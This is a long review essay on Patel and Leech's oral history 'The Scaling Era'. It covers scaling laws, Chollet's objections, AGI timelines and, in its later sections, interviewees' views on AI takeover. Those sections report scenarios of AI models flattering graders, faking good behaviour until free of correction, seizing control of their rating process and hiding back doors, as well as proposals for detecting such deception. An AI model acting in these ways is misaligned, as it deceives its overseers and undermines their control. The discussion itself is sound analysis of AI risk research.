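# "The Scaling Era" by Dwarkesh Patel and Gavin Leech: how an oral history sets views of AI against one another

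## What the book is and how it arranges its interviews

*The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025* is a book of interview excerpts about artificial intelligence by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with the researcher Gavin Leech, published by Stripe Press, an imprint of the payments company Stripe. The speakers include heads of AI companies (Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta), people who build and study the systems, and outsiders such as the economist Tyler Cowen. They also include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Nearly all of the excerpts come from Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast*. Patel and Leech cut up the interviews and sorted the pieces by question, so people who spoke to Patel on different days, mostly one at a time, appear a page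 apart and seem to be arguing with one another.

*The Scaling Era* came out as a digital edition on 25 March 2025, according to Apple's listing. The hardback followed in the autumn, on 8 October according to the bookseller Better Read and on 20 November in Britain according to the Portobello Bookshop. Some pages give July 2025, including an early trade listing under the working title *Oral History of the Scaling Era*, but that date is most likely left over from an abandoned schedule. Anyone who reviewed the book in spring 2025 was reading the digital edition.

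### The podcast and the two authors

Patel started the show in 2020 as a computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin. American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*, a review essay from spring 2026, gives the fullest account of what followed. The show was then called *The Lunar Society*, after an eighteenth-century Birmingham club of industrialists and natural philosophers. The first guests were economists from George Mason University, and Patel often recorded from a bedroom. AI gradually became the show's main subject. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Patel had put out interviews with Yudkowsky and with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI. The book draws on about twenty of the show's more than a hundred conversations.

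Leech has a doctorate in AI from Bristol and cofounded the research consultancy Arb Research. Leech's *Academic CV* lists a job as the podcast's head of research in 2024 and 2025, which included leading the writing of the book. Booksellers credit Leech as either co-author or editor. Since the interviewees do most of the talking, "writing" here presumably means the explanatory text around the interviews.

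### The terms a reader needs

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, from large amounts of text. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Scaling means improving models by increasing their size, training data and compute. The book's title refers to the period in which this became the main route to better AI. In *Dwarkesh Patel*, a Limitless interview about the book, Patel estimated that developers had roughly quadrupled the compute behind the leading system every year for a decade. By that estimate, the leading systems of 2025 took hundreds of thousands of times more compute than those of the early 2010s.

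Much of the book's argument depends on two terms that are easy to confuse, "scaling laws" and "the scaling hypothesis". Scaling laws are measurements made between 2020 and 2022 by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, who showed that a model's error in predicting the next token falls in a regular, forecastable way as size, data and compute grow. The scaling hypothesis is a bet, based on those measurements, that continued scaling will produce general intelligence. Someone can accept every scaling law and still reject the hypothesis, because a curve of prediction error doesn't show whether or when a model will be able to do a scientist's job.

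Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any mental task a human can. The speakers do not agree on a more exact definition, which causes trouble later. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

### From interview to chapter

The choice of guests depends first on whom Patel wants to talk to. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from the day of the digital launch, Patel said his main test is whether he would enjoy spending one or two weeks on a person's complete writings and interviews. Influential people often ask to come on, and he usually turns them down. Fame does not bring in many listeners anyway. The show's most popular guest by far is Sarah Paine, a scholar few people had heard of, ahead of Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. Choosing guests this way is sensible for a podcast, but it means nobody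 designed the group as a sample of expert opinion, so the number of speakers in the book who hold a view is weak evidence of how many researchers hold it.

Some of the guests are Patel's friends. Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researchers who both speak in the book, asked the questions in that episode. Patel told them that the podcast's output comes from them "and a couple other people" feeding him ideas, in a group chat and in person. He also thanked Leopold Aschenbrenner, another speaker in the book, for early support from a foundation Aschenbrenner used to run, when the show had a couple of hundred listeners.

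Patel has never worked for an AI lab, and American Affairs argues that this leaves him free of financial conflicts of interest. But he said in the launch-day episode that he put the advertising money that came in after the Zuckerberg interview straight into Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies train on. This doesn't show that he went easy on anyone, and guests' trust in him probably explains why they think aloud in such technical detail. These ties matter because a guest in a one-to-one interview has to answer only the host's objections, and Patel picks up many of his ideas from people who work at the labs.

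Some of the conversations run past seven hours. Patel and Leech extract short passages, tidy the speech a little (sentences still break off and restart) and lay them out like a film script. Each chapter contains about a dozen passages. *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, a review in the magazine Arena, lists the eight chapters as scaling, evals, internals, safety, inputs, impact, explosion and timelines. American Affairs puts inputs second, but the early trade listing also has it fifth, so fifth is probably right.

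The first chapter is about why bigger models get better. "Evals" covers the tests that researchers use to measure what a model can do. "Internals" is about interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The safety chapter is mostly about alignment. "Inputs" covers the data, chips, electricity and money that more scaling would require. The impact chapter covers the consequences for economies and states. "Explosion" is short for intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The timelines chapter collects guesses about when AGI will arrive.

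The book's material stops earlier than its subtitle suggests. Arena puts the cutoff at November 2024. That date is consistent with the complaint in saahityaedams' *The Scaling Era Book Review* (2025) that the book skips two developments from the months before publication: the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The cutoff conflicts with American Affairs' statement that Nadella is among the people surveyed, because the podcast's feed dates his episode to 19 February 2025, three months later. The publisher's description of *The Scaling Era* does not mention him either. He may have been added late, but the reviewer was more likely thinking of the podcast, so it is safer not to count him as one of the book's voices.

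Two of the interviews had not been published before. According to the publisher, they are the ones with Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and Jared Kaplan, a physicist and cofounder of Anthropic. In a note on the book's Goodreads page, Leech names John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, instead of Kaplan. This looks like a mistake, since Patel named Kaplan as one of the two on launch day and the podcast had already released an episode with Schulman in May 2024.

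Patel and Leech added supporting material to the interview excerpts. A four-page primer on machine learning comes first, and each chapter opens with a summary they wrote. Definitions of technical terms appear in the margins, with footnotes and diagrams. The publisher advertises "over 170 definitions and visualizations" and Leech counts 140 definitions, figures that agree if about thirty of the items are visualizations. The book ends with profiles of the speakers, a glossary, a bibliography and a few reprinted essays. One of these, "The Bitter Lesson" by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, explains why raw compute tends to beat hand-designed methods. The references and glossary made up about half of the book on one reviewer's Kindle.

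Patel explains that he included this apparatus because the episode with Bricken and Douglas left so many concepts unexplained that listeners wrote their own blog posts and flashcards about them. The book is an attempt to do the same for every interview. The added material helps newcomers follow more of the conversation, but it also puts the editors' framing ahead of the speakers' words. Each chapter opens with a summary, while the speakers get no introduction unless the reader turns to the profiles.

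### A debate that never took place

In *The Scaling Era*, Patel is usually the only person who heard both sides of a disagreement. In a debate, a speaker can deny a premise, ask what a word means or concede a point, and the opponent has to respond. The book's speakers usually couldn't do this with each other, though Bricken and Douglas recorded their episode together and could correct each other. Who goes first, how long each person gets and who has the last word are editorial choices.

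The start of the first chapter is typical. On page 23 Amodei discusses why the scaling laws hold and says that "we still don't know". Kaplan follows on page 24. On page 26 Sutskever discusses whether skill at predicting the next token will carry over into real reasoning, and on page 27 Carl Shulman, another Open Philanthropy adviser, discusses what biological evolution implies about the limits of intelligence. The question changes twice in five pages, and none of the four is replying to another, although the sequence reads as a conversation.

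The method makes it easier to compare what people said. Patel says that he has asked a great many AI researchers why scaling works, and concludes, "I don't think we understand." A reader can see this in a few pages, while a podcast listener would have to piece it together from remarks scattered over dozens of hours. It is also more convincing because the researchers were interviewed separately, although they are not fully independent, since many of them know each other and many listen to Patel's podcast. Even Patel, who conducted every interview, said that reading the excerpts page by page showed him how the ideas connected.

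The most serious loss is rebuttal. A good answer to a claim appears in the book only if Patel thought to raise it or another guest happened to give it. Yudkowsky's silence on an objection printed on the next page is not a concession, because he may never have heard it.

Arranging the interviews by topic also hides when they took place. Sutskever's interview comes from the first months after ChatGPT. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist and early believer in scaling, dates his own to August 2024 in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. The available models changed a great deal in between, so a phrase like "current systems" means something different in each conversation. The arrangement also hides whatever a speaker said ten minutes earlier to qualify a remark. Branwen did not want audio or video of himself published, so the episode that listeners heard is a re-enactment.

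### The timelines chapter

In the last and shortest chapter, six pages long, the speakers get the same question: when will AGI arrive? Their answers range from 2025 to 2040, and some decline to give one. American Affairs calls the result an "apples-to-apples comparison" and the only direct one in the book. But Patel and Leech warn in a footnote to the chapter's title, quoted in Arena, that "each interviewee uses a different definition of AGI". If the footnote is right, the comparison is much less direct than it looks.

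Two thresholds Amodei has used show how much the definition matters. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he described a model that would seem like "a generally well educated human" over an hour's conversation, and thought it could be two or three years away (2025 or 2026). In early 2025 he wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", AI comparable to a new nation of highly intelligent people, and said it could come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the two statements and judged them consistent. They forecast different things, since passing for an educated person in conversation is a much lower bar than doing the work of a nation of geniuses.

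Suppose one speaker answers 2026 with the conversation in mind, and another answers 2030 with the data centre in mind. Their answers are four years apart, but they may expect exactly the same future. If both answer 2030, one for each threshold, they seem to agree, but the one who expects only conversation by then believes in far slower progress. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the list of years without the definitions. They can't fall back on a standard meaning either. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* finds "surprisingly little consensus" on the term AGI, even though the leading labs have all named it as their goal.

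The dates can also differ in what they are based on. Arena reports that Kaplan estimates training an AGI will take 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP, which is ten thousand to a hundred thousand times the 10^25 that Arena gives for the largest models of the time. He expects to see it by 2030, with a 10 to 30 per cent chance that he is "just kind of nuts". Unlike a hunch about 2030, his date combines a forecast of how much computation people will pay for with an assumption about how much is enough, and either could be wrong without the other.

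The interviews also took place at different times, so "in a few years" refers to a later date when said in late 2024 than in early 2023. By the time the hardback reached the shops, the earliest year on the list was nearly over.

Whatever each speaker meant by AGI, nobody who gave a date went past 2040, so American Affairs is broadly right that this group thinks in years rather than generations. But the group is limited to people Patel found interesting enough to spend two weeks reading.

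## The disagreement over whether scaling leads to general intelligence

Kaplan's forecast of AGI by 2030 depends on the scaling hypothesis. The book's first chapter opens with Amodei, Kaplan, Sutskever and Shulman, in turn, giving reasons to believe that hypothesis. Amodei and Kaplan discuss why prediction error falls so steadily as models grow, while Sutskever and Shulman discuss whether a system that kept growing this way would become intelligent.

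### Four answers to why scaling works

Amodei says nobody knows why bigger models keep getting better. In *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the 2023 interview with Patel, he offered a guess and warned that it wasn't rigorous. Language has a few very common patterns, such as the usual order of nouns and verbs, and a very long tail of rarer and subtler ones. A small model learns the common patterns, and each tenfold increase in scale lets a model learn more of the rare ones. This would explain why models improve with scale, but Amodei admits it doesn't explain why they improve so smoothly that researchers can sometimes forecast the error to several significant figures.

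Those forecasts cover only the average error. Amodei compares them to climate statistics, which are much easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Nobody could say in advance when models would learn to add or to write code. Even a skill that seems to appear suddenly can develop gradually. The probability a model gives to the correct sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model prints it. The scaling hypothesis depends on abilities like these, which Amodei finds hard to forecast.

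Kaplan is the only one of the four with a formula. Patel said on launch day that Kaplan's excerpt explains scaling through "data manifolds", an idea that *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) sets out in full. A manifold is a surface that can have many dimensions. A photograph of a face contains millions of pixel values, but far fewer numbers (the angle of the head, the lighting, the shape of the jaw) would capture most of the difference between one face and another. The count of those numbers is the data's intrinsic dimension, *d*. Training a model amounts to fitting a function over the surface.

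Suppose a model with *N* parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, can divide a *d*-dimensional surface into about *N* patches. The width of each patch then shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), since halving the width takes twice as many patches on a line, four times as many on a square and eight times as many in a cube. If the model fits a flat piece to each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d). Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the loss by 68 per cent when *d* = 8, but by only 21 per cent when *d* = 40.

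The theory counts as an explanation because it predicts a number that could have turned out wrong. Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension and the rate of improvement separately, in experiments where one network generated the data and another learned from it, and the results matched the theory. But the formula doesn't refer to reasoning, and the theory takes the structure of the data as given. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), a blog post, notes that why data should have this structure is still an open question, although similar power laws appear in word frequencies, wealth and many other places.

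Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. He argued that people with thoughts, feelings and ideas wrote the text, so a system that predicts their words very well must have learned a good deal about these. It could then go beyond its sources. If asked what a person of exceptional wisdom would do, it might extrapolate correctly even if no such person exists. When Patel objected that models were bad at multi-step reasoning, Sutskever replied that they were quite good if allowed to think out loud, and that special training would improve them further.

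Sutskever was right about the special training, which is roughly how the later reasoning models came about. But the main argument is weaker than it sounds, because it describes what a nearly perfect predictor would need to know, and real models can lower their error a long way with shortcuts and memorised phrases. He himself thought it "quite likely" that the existing approach would not be quite the final form of AGI.

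Shulman argues by analogy with evolution. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose neuron counts across species suggest that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have a longer childhood. Shulman compares these differences to building a bigger model and training it for longer.

Shulman argues that other animals did not scale up their brains as humans did because they die too soon. A small mammal with a 50 per cent chance of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of surviving a 30-month childhood, so it would probably die before benefiting from a big brain that needs years of learning. Language and technology made learning more useful to humans, who also lived long enough to benefit from it. AI models have no predators, and the cost of training them rises roughly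 in proportion to the length of training.

The analogy makes it plausible that scale was a large part of how human intelligence arose, but it can't show that LLMs are the right thing to scale. Rodent brains gain far fewer neurons as they grow than primate brains do, so size helped only animals that already had a suitable brain design. Supporters of scaling compare the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to the primate brain, but a sceptic can just as easily compare it to the rodent brain.

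### Chollet's objection

François Chollet created Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks, and was a researcher at Google when Patel interviewed him in June 2024. American Affairs identifies him as the book's main dissenter on whether existing models are truly intelligent. He argues in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that supporters of scaling confuse skill with intelligence. He defines skill as the ability to do a particular task, and intelligence as the ability to master a task someone was not prepared for, quickly and from very little data.

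Chollet describes an LLM as a huge store of small programs. When the model gets a familiar type of maths problem, it retrieves the right template and fills in the new numbers. A bigger model holds more templates, so it does better on most tests, but he thinks it is no more intelligent, because the number of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. He said LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, whereas a system that had grasped the method could handle any shift.

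Chollet designed ARC, the first of the ARC-AGI tests, to separate the two. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids, an input and its correct output, using at most ten symbols. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new input. For example, every input might show a shape with a gap in its outline and every output the same shape with the gap closed, a rule that a small child could apply. Each puzzle has a different rule, and solving it takes only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and what makes something an object, so memorised knowledge should be of little use.

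Patel first suggested that models trained on images as well as text would do better, since an LLM received ARC's grids as strings of numbers. Chollet replied that the grids were small and easy to read as sequences, and that the models failed because the rules were unfamiliar. Patel then said that people vary too. Chollet said that average people had scored about 85 per cent. Patel doubted that they were average, because they were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. He also pointed to a small model by Jack Cole that had scored 35 per cent, which seemed to him to be at the low end of the human range. Chollet replied that Cole's model had been trained on millions of generated puzzles and was trained again on each test puzzle before answering. He said that it would score one or two per cent without that last step.

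Patel then brought up Google's Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model was reusing a template from its vast training data. This is his least convincing answer, because if learning an unfamiliar language from a book counts as reusing a template, almost anything an LLM could do would seem to count, apart from solving ARC.

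Patel also asked when a boss would notice that an LLM had replaced a programmer. Chollet said it would probably be on the first day, and predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. But he accepted that memorisation could automate almost anything in a world that didn't change. So the two men could agree about much of the economic impact and still disagree about whether to call the cause intelligence.

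Their real disagreement was over how hard the missing piece would be to add. Patel said many supporters of scaling agreed that models needed to adapt or think harder while answering, but regarded this as a fairly simple addition to a big model. Chollet replied that it was "not a technical detail" but the whole problem. He said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to something truly new. If an LLM-type model scored 80 per cent on ARC without training that anticipated the test, he said, AGI would "quite possibly" be on the way.

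### Whether association could be enough

The book's chapter on internals bears on this disagreement because it covers what happens inside a model between question and answer. In their interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bricken described an LLM's computation as a boat going down a river. The boat carries the model's current guess at the next token, and at each layer it can pick up passengers, which are information from earlier in the text or from long-term memory. Douglas compared the boat to a computer's working memory. Early layers seem to work out what the words mean, middle layers do most of the problem-solving, and the last ones turn the result back into a token.

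Bricken thinks most intelligence is pattern matching on top of layers of associative memory. One memory can call up another, which calls up a third, and simple associations can combine into abstract ones. When Patel asked about Sherlock Holmes, who deduces things instead of just remembering them, Bricken said he thought this was higher-level association too. From the second layer on, a model searches its memory using combinations of everything it has already retrieved, so its queries can become more sophisticated with each layer.

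Bricken therefore accepts most of Chollet's description of how LLMs work but rejects his conclusion. Chollet's position leaves some room for this, since he said people always mix pattern matching with real reasoning, even when proving a theorem. But Bricken called his own view a "hot take" and admitted he couldn't say precisely where storage ends and reasoning begins. His evidence was a resemblance between the transformer's attention mechanism, which selects relevant information, and circuits in the cerebellum. This is suggestive, but it is another analogy. Nobody in the conversation showed a circuit in an LLM building a new method.

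### The essays behind the dispute

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues from the history of the field, in which attempts to build human knowledge into chess and speech recognition programs kept losing to simpler methods that used more computation. Arena goes too far in taking this to mean that changes to a model's architecture matter far less than scale. Amodei told Patel that older types of network would have improved at a different rate, partly because they could not use text from as far back as transformers can.

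Branwen's "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020) applied the same lesson to language models. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to. Branwen argued that larger models would develop more such abilities, because learning general skills eventually becomes the easiest way to keep improving at prediction. Branwen later summarised the idea as the triumph of compute over elegance.

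Patel wrote his own contribution, *Will scaling work?*, in late 2023 as a dialogue between a believer and a skeptic. The skeptic thinks that good text is about to run out and that the standard tests mostly measure recall. The believer points out that GPT-4 was made with a simple method and cost a tiny share of Microsoft's revenue, and asks why progress should stop exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning. In their best exchange, about compression, the believer says that the most efficient way to compress a physics textbook is to understand the physics. The skeptic answers that training did the compressing, so the finished model may hold the result without being able to produce another like it. The skeptic's example is Einstein, who was intelligent because he came up with relativity, which other people can learn without having his intelligence.

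Patel ended by giving a 70 per cent chance that scaling, combined with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the skeptic was right about LLMs and similar models. In 2025 he was somewhat more cautious, and told Limitless there was a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040 by any route.

### Data, chips and electricity

Even if scaling would work in principle, it needs enough inputs. Training runs would have to grow by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to get from 10^25 FLOP to Kaplan's estimate of 10^29 to 10^30. At Patel's figure of a fourfold increase every year, this would take between six and a half and eight and a half years. To get there in the six years from the end of 2024 to the end of 2030, compute would have to grow by a factor of about 4.6 to 6.8 a year. The starting point of 10^25 may be a little low, since Patel's essay implies about 10^26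 for the biggest models of 2023, which would make the required increase ten times smaller.

The amount of compute required is very uncertain. The skeptic in Patel's essay extrapolates from the scaling curves that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP. That is at least 100,000 times Kaplan's figure, even though writing a paper sounds like a narrower ability.

Data need not grow as fast as compute. Under DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule, the efficient way to use more compute is to increase model size and data by equal factors. Because compute is proportional to their product, Kaplan's range calls for about 100 to 320 times as much data. The skeptic's larger run leaves data short by a factor of 100,000, far too much for small efficiency gains to cover.

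Amodei guessed in 2023 that data would not be an obstacle, because there were many sources and ways to generate more, but he declined to give details. Sutskever said the same year that text would run out one day and that developers would need another way to improve models by then. The main candidate was to have models produce their own training material by repeatedly attempting hard problems and being rewarded for the attempts that succeed. Patel's believer expects this to work once a model gets even one attempt in a hundred right. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so it may not replace text everywhere. Leech still doubted in February 2026 that the data limit had gone away.

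Money and chips are easier to estimate. Shulman thought that companies could pay for a 100-billion-dollar training run and make the chips for it in existing factories, while a trillion-dollar run would require new factories, which take years to build. In that conversation, Patel used 100 million dollars as an example figure for GPT-4, so spending alone could increase compute by a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of 10 to 100 would have to come from cheaper computation. Shulman also pointed out that if the 100 billion dollars did not produce AGI, spending could then rise only about as fast as the economy, and progress would slow.

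A 100-day training run of 10^29 FLOP would also need about 30 million of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip when most of the interviews took place, and 40 gigawatts of power, more than Britain's average electricity demand. Newer chips are more energy-efficient, but a run at the top of Kaplan's range would need ten times as much computation.

### How the dispute has moved

The first big test of Chollet's position came a month after the book's material ends. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5 per cent on the original ARC at its most expensive setting. Six months earlier, Chollet had doubted that an LLM would reach 80 per cent within a year. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public ARC puzzles, so the test was not quite as clean as he had asked for. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats o3 as a search through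 possible lines of reasoning, each serving as a new program for the puzzle. On that reading, Chollet was right that something more than a bigger store of templates was needed. But the people Patel had cited were closer to right about how hard it would be to add.

Chollet's team then made harder tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version. Later models did far better. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment in the third version, while leading models scored under 1 per cent.

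Supporters of scaling can point out that models took about five years to do well on the first test but made large gains on the second much sooner. A sceptic can answer that the best models' scores dropped to almost zero on each new version, while people had no trouble. That answer gets weaker if models solve each version faster than the one before. The claim that systems built on LLMs cannot adapt to unfamiliar puzzles at all is no longer plausible. It is less clear whether the gains vindicate scaling, because much of the improvement came from new training methods and from letting models think for longer.

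Sutskever's later statements suggest that page 26 does not give his settled opinion. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, from November 2025, he dated the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025 and said he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and compared them to a student who wins at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours and memorising every technique. Another student does well after only 100 hours and goes on to have the better career. This is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. By then Sutskever had started Safe Superintelligence, a company whose strategy relied on new research, so he had a commercial reason to emphasise research, just as the heads of larger labs have one to praise scale.

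Two other interviews from autumn 2025 raise similar doubts. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI cofounder, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was still a decade away and that the remaining problems were "tractable" but difficult. Sutton went further, arguing that LLMs are a dead end because they imitate people and do not learn from the results of their own actions. Supporters of scaling like to cite Sutton's essay, but he does not think that LLMs, their main example, follow it. American Affairs plays down both interviews because even these doubters expect AI to be at least a trillion-dollar industry. This is fair to Karpathy, whose doubts are mostly about timing, but Sutton objects to the method.

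Amodei's view has changed least. He told Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he would not have predicted the specific direction coding took. Patel kept asking why, if models generalise so well, companies have to build so many separate training exercises for them and can't let them learn on the job as people do. According to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei answered that more data and more of this training plainly work, and that models generalise from them.

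## The disagreement over AI takeover, runaway progress and economic growth

The book's chapters on safety, impact and explosion are about what would happen if the supporters of scaling were right. The speakers disagree about whether people could control AGI, how quickly it would improve itself and how much richer it would make the world. American Affairs reports that some think current safety methods are adequate, while others think companies are building systems they can't reliably control.

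### Yudkowsky's case for near-certain disaster

The argument Yudkowsky made to Patel in spring 2023 starts from the claim that training a model to predict human text doesn't give it a human mind. Patel had suggested that a model that learns from human writing would begin with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress, who doesn't become Buffy the Vampire Slayer by playing her. He argued that a system that can imitate anyone on the internet must be different from all of them. To imitate clever people well, it also has to plan and reflect as they do, and Yudkowsky doesn't trust that it will use all of this ability for the imitation.

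Yudkowsky then argues that the system's goals would almost certainly leave no room for people. Training rewards good predictions, and the system picks up various drives that happened to go along with them. Once it is capable enough, it rearranges the world to suit those drives. Even an AI whose only goal was predictable text would be better off without humans, who are hard to predict. Patel replies that it might keep people as a source of data. Yudkowsky answers that with the people gone there would be nothing left to predict, and that a hopeful story becomes less likely with each added detail.

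Yudkowsky also thinks there is too little time to solve alignment, which he did not expect anyone to do within a few years. He wanted governments to halt large training runs while scientists worked on making humans more intelligent. Shulman reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of an AI takeover that kills people at 95 to 98 per cent or more. Yudkowsky gave better than even odds that GPT-5 would not end the world, so his near-certainty is about later systems.

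Patel's best objection was that being unable to rely on a good outcome is very different from having no hope of one. Yudkowsky makes a strong case that nobody should rely on a good outcome. To get to 95 per cent, he also has to show that almost every set of goals training might produce would be lethal, and he mostly asserts this. He allowed that learning from human text might make a good outcome ten times likelier, but said that ten times almost nothing is still almost nothing. This will only persuade someone who already accepts that the chance was almost nothing to begin with. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, an alignment researcher's reply to a different podcast interview, puts the chance of doom at about 5 per cent. It argues that human values form by a fairly simple process, which developers might be able to guide in an AI.

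### Why Shulman and Christiano give lower odds

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. This estimate excludes futures in which people willingly share power with AIs. In the 2000s he might have said 10 per cent, because he hoped there would be another 40 or 50 years to prepare.

He accepts much of Yudkowsky's worry. Human graders make mistakes, and a model trained on their grades can learn to exploit those mistakes. Many people reject the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, so a model may score better by telling graders what they want to hear. It might then behave well only while people have power over it, like the daughters who flattered King Lear until he gave them his kingdom.

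But Shulman denies that training must push a mind all the way to whatever goal would score highest. The human brain rewards pleasure, yet many people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them only pleasure, because they care about how their children are, not just about feeling that they are well. Training can therefore produce roughly the right motives, and he adds that they need not be perfect. By his account, even Yudkowsky thinks that software copies of human brains would give humanity a good chance, so an AI about as trustworthy as a very ethical person might be enough.

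Developers also have tools that police lack. They can check a thousand random pieces of an AI's work and train it on the results, which changes every later copy, whereas police who catch one criminal in a million deter almost nobody. AIs plotting a revolt would have to keep doing good work throughout, including on plans to prevent revolts.

All this depends on the checkers recognising bad work. Patel asked why they would notice a back door that a very clever system had hidden in a program. Shulman proposed training AIs to hide back doors, so that researchers can study examples of deception and build something like a lie detector from the model's internal workings. That seems promising for systems about as clever as the ones in the examples. It is less reassuring for much cleverer ones, and Shulman agrees that the methods still need developing.

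Arena confirms that the book includes another of Patel's questions to Shulman, about whether rogue AIs would be easy to stop because they depend on global supply chains. In the interview, Shulman said this dependence would help only a little, since the AIs could hide their intentions until the supply chains had built what they needed. He thought the main benefit was that governments could use the supply chains to regulate AI beforehand.

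Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In the October 2023 interview *Paul Christiano*, he described to Patel two ways AI could lead to disaster. An AI that has learned to seek high ratings might seize control of the rating process. Or an AI might pursue an unrelated goal, behave well during training because misbehaviour would get it corrected, and misbehave once it was free to. He thought GPT-4 was already close to being able to show weak versions of the first.

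Yudkowsky's argument would apply even to a world with one AI developer. In Christiano's most likely bad scenario, competition causes much of the harm. AIs write the code and run the businesses, increasingly dealing with other AIs, and people gradually lose track of what is going on. When something goes wrong, people may still be able to turn the systems off but find that doing so would be too damaging. A country whose army depends on robots can't switch them off in the middle of a war. Companies also release systems they don't fully understand because they expect their rivals to be more reckless.

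Christiano had what Patel called "relatively modest timelines" in 2023, with 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. By November 2026 he was much more alarmed, telling Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. If developers did not slow down, he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within the year, and a takeover risk well above 10 per cent. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a more than 30 per cent chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives in that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's odds of disaster as 50 per cent if the labs go as fast as they can. Christiano's timelines have shortened considerably, but his odds of disaster once superintelligence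 arrives are still well below Yudkowsky's.

### What the heads of the companies think

The people running the labs also worry about more immediate dangers. In his 2023 interview, Amodei was concerned that models would help people make biological weapons within two or three years. He hoped interpretability would show whether a model's motives matched its behaviour. Hassabis told Patel in early 2024 that developers needed better tests for deception and secure environments for studying powerful systems. Zuckerberg, interviewed that April, thought concentrating AI in a few hands could be as dangerous as spreading it widely. This was part of his case for releasing Meta's models openly, though he would not promise to release every one.

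All three assume that developers can learn enough from each generation of AI to handle the next, which Yudkowsky denies. They also have a commercial interest in that assumption being true. In the 2023 conversation with Christiano, Patel said he had asked Amodei and Sutskever what a good world after AGI would look like and had not received a satisfying answer.

### When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

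Much of the disagreement about risk is about how long people will have to study systems of roughly human ability. Shulman would be less worried if they had decades, but he thinks an intelligence explosion could cut this to months. Better AI does more research, which produces still better AI, but new ideas tend to get harder to find. The loop speeds up only if each improvement adds more research ability than the next one requires.

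Shulman explained this to Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, with figures from the history of computer chips. Over the period he cited, computing per dollar improved a million-fold, while the labour needed to keep improving it grew 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of performance for just over four doublings of labour, so each doubling of labour produced almost five doublings of performance. This looks like diminishing returns when people do the work. But if AIs did it, a million times as much computing could run roughly a million times as many researchers, far more than the 18-fold increase the industry needed.

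Shulman expects the loop to begin with software, because a better program can run on every existing chip at once, while a new chip design takes months to manufacture. He puts the doubling time for software efficiency at about eight months, and guesses that each doubling would take 25 to 35 per cent more work than the one before.

Suppose AIs do all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles how much research they can do. If the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much work as the previous one, they finish it in 1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65 times the time. If it takes 2.5 times as much work, they need 1.25 times the time.

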